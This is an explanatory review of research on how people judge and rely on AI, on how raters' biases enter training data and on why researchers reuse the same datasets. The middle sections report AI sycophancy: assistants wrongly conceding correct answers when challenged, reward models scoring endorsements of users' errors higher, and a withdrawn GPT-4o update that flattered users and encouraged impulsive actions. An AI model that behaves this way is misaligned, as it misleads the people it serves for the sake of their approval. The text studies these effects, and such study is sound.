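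Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain whether people bet on the model or the human. On average, people who had seen both perform still expected the model to be more accurate than they were. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

Participants in the original studies had to choose one forecaster and accept all of its forecasts. In three further studies, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*). The apparent loss of trust may therefore be partly a reluctance to give up control. A doctor who can overrule a diagnostic program already has that control, so the original studies may overstate how readily doctors would abandon a program after an error.

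Algorithm aversion is compatible with the preference for algorithmic advice that Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), because it is not a general dislike of algorithms. The participants Dietvorst and colleagues studied were also more confident in the model than in the human until they saw the model perform.

### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures can affect how they judge it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students used an AI tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well and four involved things it recognised badly. All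 the students checked the same rules, but about half started with the ones the tool handled well and the rest with the ones it handled badly.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules. Those who saw its weaknesses first later underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Showing students why the tool had selected a video did not prevent either effect. Both effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation between students.

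The underestimates are a clearer sign of bias than the extra mistakes. Both groups had checked the same rules by the time they gave their estimates, so the order should not have mattered. The extra mistakes could have come from reasonable trust in a tool that had worked well so far.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of 40 images, and its errors came mostly early for some people and mostly late for others. On difficult images where the AI was wrong, people's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average if most errors came early and 24% if most came late. Both groups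 gave the AI almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

In the second experiment, the AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in the first session. The researchers then told participants that the AI was being updated, and everyone saw the same images and boxes in a second session. The AI's earlier accuracy had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with it or trusted it in the second session. However, participants who believed the AI had changed had good reason to set aside their first impression, so the result can't show that first impressions fade when a system stays the same.

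The tasks may explain why the two teams' results differ. People could check a box by looking at the photograph, but students had to watch videos to check the search tool. First impressions may matter more when checking takes more effort.

Neither team's results are good evidence of availability bias. Recent events are usually easier to recall, so availability alone would give the latest errors the most influence. Where order clearly mattered in these experiments, the early cases had more influence, which fits anchoring better.

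### Generalising from one task to another

Someone who remembers an AI's record perfectly can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who fails at simple arithmetic will probably fail at calculus too, but an AI system can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that they find hard. For example, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that a model may define a concept such as metaphor correctly but fail to recognise examples of it.

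Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect an AI to find the same tasks difficult as they do. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. But participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

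Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another. Success on a problem that 80% of people failed raised their estimate by about 11 points more than success on one that 10% failed. Failure on the easier problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on the harder one. Participants had no way of knowing that how hard people found a problem was irrelevant for this model, so their first guesses were reasonable, though wrong.

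Many people, but not all, corrected this mistake with experience. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems to either humans or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was better at the hard ones (66% against 23%). When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a person, 55% of participants ended up dividing the problems correctly, and 34% gave the AI all of them. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended up dividing the problems correctly, and 15% gave the AI all of them.

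*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

However, people don't generalise from every result. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 judgements in which people saw a model's answer to one question and estimated its chance of answering another correctly. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers changed estimates more often than right ones, which is reasonable if people expected the model to be right.

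Some of these changes in confidence were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues also argue that more capable models can mislead people more when errors are costly. Their evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 matched people's expectations worst of eight models when people would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392.

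*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether an AI tool's failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

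People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the new diagrams included both easy and hard ones. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams might bid less for those and more for the hard ones, which would leave their average bid unchanged. The averages therefore can't show whether people generalised correctly.

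The number of failures did matter, but less than the reward would justify if people expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate:

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell by 6 cents as failures rose from one to five, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Cautious bids made sense because ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams. Still, the bids show no sign that people overreacted to additional errors. The researchers also told participants the tool's error rate before bidding, so participants didn't have to rely on memory.

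Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a striking failure. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The wrong answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than a comparison of baby food brands.

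When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But participants hadn't seen those answers, and they could reasonably have taken a bizarre reply as a sign of a badly made chatbot.

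Remembered failures also go out of date. Newer models succeeded on the film questions, so someone who still judges AI by the original chatbot's answers may remember those answers accurately but badly underestimate the newer models.

### Publicised incidents and news coverage

There is little evidence that news about AI failures or successes changes how people use AI. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how often they read or watched material about AI, including news, films and research papers. Among people who had seen five failures on easy diagrams, those who rarely or never read or watched such material bid 9 cents less than those who did at least weekly. People who follow AI may be less surprised by these failures because they already know that it can fail at simple tasks. But they may also like AI more, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

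In the 2012 US presidential election, forecaster Nate Silver's model correctly predicted the result in all 50 states, and many journalists called this a triumph for statistical prediction (Dietvorst et al., 2015). Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that the enthusiasm would extend to algorithms that made visible mistakes, but they had no data on whether people's use of algorithms changed after Silver's success.

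The effect of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is equally unclear, because the later experiment with civil servants had no comparable group who hadn't heard about the scandal. To measure an incident's effect, researchers would need to record how people used AI before and after it, and compare those who heard about it with similar people who didn't.

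## How do the biases of human raters enter training data?

People's biases can affect an AI system before anyone uses it, because people supply many of the examples it learns from. In pre-annotation, raters check labels that another AI has proposed, and any wrong label they accept enters the dataset as a correct answer. Other raters create preference data by choosing between pairs of AI answers. If they tend to pick answers that agree with the user, training on their choices can make a model agree with users more often, even if the data contain no false labels.

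### Checking an AI's suggested labels

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US residents to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. For each figure, participants saw a table from a report and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task. Experts had already established the right answers.

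Every participant saw the same ten tables. For the first three, the AI's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to give participants a good or bad first impression of it. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. They also randomised two other conditions. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. And some learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received.

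People who had to supply a correction missed more of the wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. In their summary, Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors and conclude that the requirement reduced engagement. But overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), and a statistical model that accounted for people's age, attitudes and other characteristics showed no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, without making them less accurate overall.

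Whether that reluctance would harm a real dataset depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 95 of every 100 suggestions are correct, reviewers have far more chances to make a correct figure wrong than to miss an error, so some reluctance could improve the data. The accuracy scores also count every rejection of a wrong suggestion as a success, even if the person then entered another wrong figure.

The first three suggestions had no clear effect on how people treated the rest. Early experience did matter in Nourani and colleagues' experiment, but checking was easier here because the evidence was on the same screen. The bonus had no clear effect either, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it.

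People who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, but more than half of the participants had not taken the survey that measured those attitudes. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, but this barely lowered their accuracy because most suggestions were wrong. Rejecting all seven without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. With a more reliable AI, the sceptics might have been less accurate than the other participants.

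How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. In one table, 79% of people rejected a correct suggested figure, but recognising that it was correct required specialist knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity. Each of these rates comes from very few tables, so they are only a rough guide to other tasks.

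Human checking can therefore change the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, 50 altered digits and 50 misapplied definitions. At the rates above, a reviewer would miss 9 of the altered digits and about 35 of the misapplied definitions, which would then make up about four fifths of the remaining errors. The mix matters because a model can learn a repeated misunderstanding as if it were a rule, while scattered typing errors have no pattern to learn. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot that similarly found errors were more systematic after pre-annotation and more random when people worked alone.

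### When agreement among raters is misleading

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people that included such a group. In the main part, participants read 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination and community support in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, they chose the themes it contained from a list that included mistrust of vaccines and a wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it. Some people worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

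| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's themes and those chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap between GPT-4's themes and those chosen by all five people | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when people's labels are the answer key (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges reflect different ways of displaying the suggestions. All five people agreed with GPT-4 most often when its themes were already highlighted on the screen. F1, in the last row, combines the share of GPT-4's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose by two thirds only because the people who wrote the answer key had seen its labels.

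The suggestions would also have changed the conclusions of anyone who used the labels for research. People found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they worked with them. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster, even though pre-annotation is commonly used to save time.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because themes are partly a matter of interpretation and a suggestion can draw attention to something people overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what texts reveal about their authors, a language model correctly linked the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to a vegetarian speaker after human annotators had missed it. Annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own, so the project could still compare independent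 judgements.

When raters have all seen the same suggestion, their errors are no longer independent, and they may agree only because they all accepted it. This makes agreement a weaker sign that labels are reliable, though researchers often use it as one. Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-annotation have often measured quality by agreement, which may overstate how good the labels are.

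Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose five people separately check each of an AI's suggestions, the majority decides, and each person misses errors as often as Beck and colleagues' participants did. The majority would miss only 4% of altered digits, compared with 18% for a single reviewer. But it would miss 82% of misapplied definitions, compared with 69%, because most people miss this kind of error. All five reviewers would approve about one in six of the misapplied definitions.

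A second AI may not be an independent check either. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 matched each other better (0.62) than either set matched the labels of people who had worked alone (0.47 and 0.44).

### How a reward model learns from choices

To train a chatbot on preference data, developers usually begin by training a separate reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. They adjust it until the scores predict which answers raters chose. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

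probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the chance for A rises towards 100% as its reward lead grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

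Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and choose the one that agrees more with the user 60% of the time. To predict this rate, the reward model must score that answer higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.41.

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. In it, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training pursues reward. If the chatbot originally gave the agreeable answer half the time, a reward gap of 0.41 has the following effect:

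| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot gives the agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' preferences. With stronger training, the less agreeable answer almost disappears, even though raters preferred it 40% of the time. The effect is smaller if the original chatbot rarely gave the agreeable answer, because training multiplies the probability that the chatbot originally gave each answer.

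The same process can reduce sycophancy. If the agreeable answer is wrong and raters value accuracy more than agreement, the correction gets the higher reward, and stronger training makes corrections more common. The size of each preference also matters. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but choose the correction 98% of the time in the tenth because agreeing would be dangerous. The average reward gap across all ten then slightly favours correction.

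Shapira and colleagues tested how publicly available reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each question generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements had the higher average reward. When the researchers sampled several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. They did not trace the scores back to the human choices used to train each reward model, so this experiment can't show how much of the problem came from raters.

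### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were among the first to look for the cause of sycophancy in preference data. They found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. To see what raters preferred, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice.

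Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the same Anthropic dataset along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. For the Anthropic dataset, paid raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public who compare models online, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The researchers used a language model to grade how much each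 answer agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Raters preferred the more agreeable answer | Both equally agreeable | Raters preferred the less agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was reasonable, because users are often right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. When they made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3 in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly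 more often than it won.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple theory that models flatter users because raters generally like agreement. The results do show that the preference for agreement varies with the raters, the claims and the instructions. But they are only modestly reassuring, because strong training can magnify a small preference, and the researchers did not train a model on these choices. The comparison also didn't hold other qualities constant, so raters may have chosen some agreeable answers because those answers were clearer or more accurate.

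A rater who prefers an agreeable answer shows confirmation bias only if they overrate its accuracy because it matches their own beliefs. If the instructions ask which answer they would rather receive, they can truthfully choose the friendlier one without being biased, and the mistake is treating that choice as evidence of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias is most likely when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the misconception expressed in the question. They predict that using separate raters would make models less sycophantic, but have not tested this.

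Removing visibly sycophantic answers from training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model became sycophantic after training on preference data with no obvious examples of it. Agreement was slightly less common in the preferred answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%), so anyone who only counted agreement would have had reason to think the data were safe. The researchers think the signal was spread thinly over many examples.

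Developers can also use an AI to compare answers, but people still decide what it should reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that sounded desirable but seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write a grading guide for each. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each guide and with one that rewarded the reverse.

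After 1,000 training steps, models trained to pursue these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite guides. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points at the end. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, so the problem comes from how particular values are defined.

### Do raters reward confidence and length?

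People can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy when they create training data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the researchers instructed language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Paid raters marked errors in the answers, including factual ones, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The raters missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

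This is a clearer mistake than a preference for agreement, because raters were told to identify false statements. Assertiveness also correlated strongly (0.68) with the quality scores. That correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assured. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did, so training on these scores would give a model much less incentive to be accurate than to answer.

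Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too.

Evidence from AI users suggests that raters may favour longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater with the same tendency would prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers, and the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores. But the participants in that study judged how likely answers were to be right rather than which of two they preferred, so any effect on preference data could be quite different in size.

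### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

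OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

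OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the test. If people like a model that agrees with them, sycophancy will raise its score on a test of how much they like it. Users also rated the answers to their own questions, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. But because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the problem the ratings caused.

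### Can people and AI amplify each other's biases?

Biased labels can produce a biased AI, whose output can make other people more biased. If those people then label data for the next AI, the bias may grow with each round. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first steps of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.

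To find out why the program exaggerated the bias, they trained it again on other sets of labels. In each, 53% of the labels were "sad", but the labels differed in accuracy:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | How often the program answered "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 65% |
| Random labels | 50% | 100% |

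A small bias in the labels is more dangerous when the data also contain many random errors. If the labels on a set of faces are mostly random, the faces give little clue to the label, so a program does best by always giving the answer that the bias made more common. If the labels are fairly accurate, the program can learn to predict them from the faces instead.

The researchers then asked 50 new people to judge the sets of faces. On their own, these people answered "sad" 50% of the time. Next, they gave an answer for each of 300 sets, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. The share of "sad" responses among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they weren't just copying it and had apparently learned its bias.

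The bias did not grow when people replaced the program at every stage, partly because people's answers were less biased than the program's and partly because participants viewed the program differently from a person. When the researchers told participants that the program's answers came from a person, the share of "sad" responses reached only 55%. Participants who thought the program was better than they were had some reason to learn from it, so a bias can spread even when people learn sensibly.

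Accurate AI had the opposite effect in another experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After people worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised people's average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small part of its own error. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers calculated that the two had equal influence.

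A similar effect appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. After people had seen these images, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The rate didn't rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

These experiments don't show that bias keeps growing, because the researchers never trained a new AI on answers from people who had learned from the first one. The original bias in the faces task also faded with practice, from 57% "sad" answers in the first block to 52% in the later ones, so some of the bias the program learned came from people's inexperience with the task. Schroeder and colleagues provide evidence for the next step by showing that GPT-4's suggestions moved people's labels towards its own. But they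 didn't train a new model on those labels, so we don't know how much of the shift would carry over.

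## Why do researchers keep using the same datasets?

Much of the testing in AI research uses a small number of datasets. A team that doesn't label its own data has to use a dataset that someone else has published, and if many teams choose the same one, its mistakes and gaps affect all of their work. Researchers may choose the same datasets for several reasons, only some of which involve a cognitive bias.

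### How concentrated is dataset use?

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) is the main historical count of dataset use. It drew on Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to datasets. Contributors added some links by hand, and software added others by searching papers for dataset names. A paper can mention a dataset without using it, so the researchers counted a use only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label, such as face recognition. Their main analysis covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks.

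They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often, and it approaches 1 if a single dataset gets nearly all the use. For *n* datasets, the formula is:

G = (sum of the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice) ÷ (2 × *n* × total uses)

Suppose a task has three datasets, and papers use one of them 90 times and the other two 5 times each. The differences between pairs are 85, 85 and 0. Counting each pair twice gives a sum of 340, so G is 340 ÷ (2 × 3 × 100), or 0.57. With only three datasets, this formula can't exceed 0.67, so Koch and colleagues corrected for small numbers by multiplying by *n* ÷ (*n* − 1), which gives 0.85 here.

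By 2020, the median coefficient for a task was 0.60. The coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text.

Koch and colleagues conclude from a rising Gini coefficient that researchers are concentrating on "fewer and fewer datasets", but the coefficient can also rise when new datasets are released and hardly used. Suppose papers use two datasets 50 times each, which gives a coefficient of 0. If eight new datasets are then used once each, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.81, although the original two's share of use falls from 100% to 93%. Researchers released many new datasets during these years, so part of the rise may come from a growing number that hardly anyone used. The catalogue's coverage also grew, from 39% of the 2015 papers at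 ten leading conferences to 69% of the 2020 papers, though the included papers received at least 86% of the citations in every year.

Researchers often borrow datasets made for a different task. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of labelled photographs made for training programs to recognise objects, but researchers also use it to test programs that generate images. In the median task, papers used borrowed datasets 57.8% of the time. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in natural language processing. Only 7.5% of image-generation papers used data made for image generation.

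In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, but researchers used them less often than datasets borrowed from other tasks. A shortage of purpose-made datasets therefore doesn't explain the borrowing. Borrowing can be reasonable, since some teams add new labels to suit the new task, but the counts don't separate these teams from those that use a borrowed dataset unchanged.

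Koch and colleagues also traced each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Twelve institutions produced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 uses. This partly follows from the concentration of use on a few datasets, so it doesn't show that researchers choose datasets for their makers' prestige. If 30 datasets accounted for half of all use, at most 30 institutions could have produced them, even if nobody cared who had made them.

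### Later counts

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked at datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, so that older ones had no head start. The most popular 22% of text datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined, and the figure for vision datasets was 21%. Among datasets of all ages, the figures were 10% for text and 5% for vision. Age therefore seems to explain some of the dominance of popular datasets, but not all of it.

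Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, used software to identify the datasets in 17,495 papers. They checked 200 of the software's matches by hand and found 185 correct. In each of four fields, more than half of the papers used at least one of that field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car.

These studies aren't fully independent checks on Koch and colleagues' findings, because all three took their list of datasets from Papers With Code. Ott and colleagues estimated that the catalogue contained only about a third of the papers that set new records on a sample of 20 datasets.

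Newer counts that don't depend on that catalogue come from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. *APS Explorer* (Vente, Heep and colleagues, 2025) examined all 58 full papers from the field's main conference in 2024. Amazon's product data appeared in 38% of them and MovieLens film ratings in 34%. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that even papers on whether results can be reproduced rely heavily on these two families of datasets.

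Developers of language models also draw on shared sources. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), most models learn from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Developers then train the models further on smaller datasets, often to teach them to follow instructions. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most of these datasets reuse material from one another and that few contain data made from scratch.

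Counting dataset names can understate how much researchers rely on the same data, because collections with different names can include the same original examples. A team might combine two such collections without realising that they overlap. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) searched for exact duplicates that had entered collections in this way and found redundancy rates of 5% in one case and 46% in another.

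Datasets without duplicates can still have similar gaps. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined five large collections of images and text. Europe, North America and Oceania accounted for 61% to 77% of the material the researchers could link to a country. A team that switched between these collections might not get a much broader picture of the world.

### Six possible explanations

Each of the following explanations could account for the popularity of a few datasets, but they predict different responses if something changes:

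| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Ease of access | Use rises when the owners let anyone download a dataset |
| Availability in memory | Researchers choose differently after seeing a full list of suitable datasets |
| Prestige of the makers | Researchers choose the same data more often under a famous institution's name |
| Reviewers' expectations | Use spreads out when a journal stops expecting results on standard datasets |
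| Cost of making data | Researchers make and use more of their own data where labelling is cheap |
| Comparability | Researchers prefer datasets with many published results, especially for comparing methods |

Counting how often datasets are used can't distinguish between these explanations, because each one predicts that a few datasets will dominate. Several may also be true at once. For example, a famous laboratory may release a large, free dataset that a smaller group couldn't afford to make, and reviewers may then come to expect results on it.

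Researchers can concentrate on one dataset even when others are equally good. *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026) states that researchers who need data look for papers similar to their own project and check which datasets those papers used. Suppose two equally good datasets start with one paper each, and every new paper copies the dataset of a randomly chosen earlier paper. In the long run, every possible split between the two is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one dataset ends up with at least 75% of all use and a 20% chance that one ends up with at least 90%.

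Researchers could keep using the same datasets even if they all had perfect memories and ignored prestige. Using the same dataset as a similar paper is also a sensible way to find data that will probably work. It becomes a problem if each researcher assumes that earlier researchers checked whether the dataset was suitable, when they had copied the choice too.

Researchers choose some datasets for convenience, because they are easy to get or cheap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in Special Publication 1270, its 2022 guidance on bias in AI, that teams needing large datasets may start from the data that exist and adapt their questions to fit, focusing on which datasets are accessible instead of which are most suitable. The guidance also lists the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search only where looking is easiest, as a human bias. A list of alternative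 datasets could help a team that never thought of looking further, but it wouldn't help a team that knows of a better dataset and can't afford it.

Researchers may reuse some datasets partly because they come from prestigious institutions. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top university or company, compared with four of the unpopular ones. This is weak evidence that prestige matters, because the samples were small and the researchers tested seven characteristics, so one could differ by chance. Top institutions may also make better datasets, which could explain their popularity.

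Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, a ranking of systems by score, while none of the unpopular ones did. Leaderboards make results easier to compare, so this difference is consistent with researchers choosing datasets for comparability. But a leaderboard can also make a dataset better known, and the people who set one up may have put more effort into the data.

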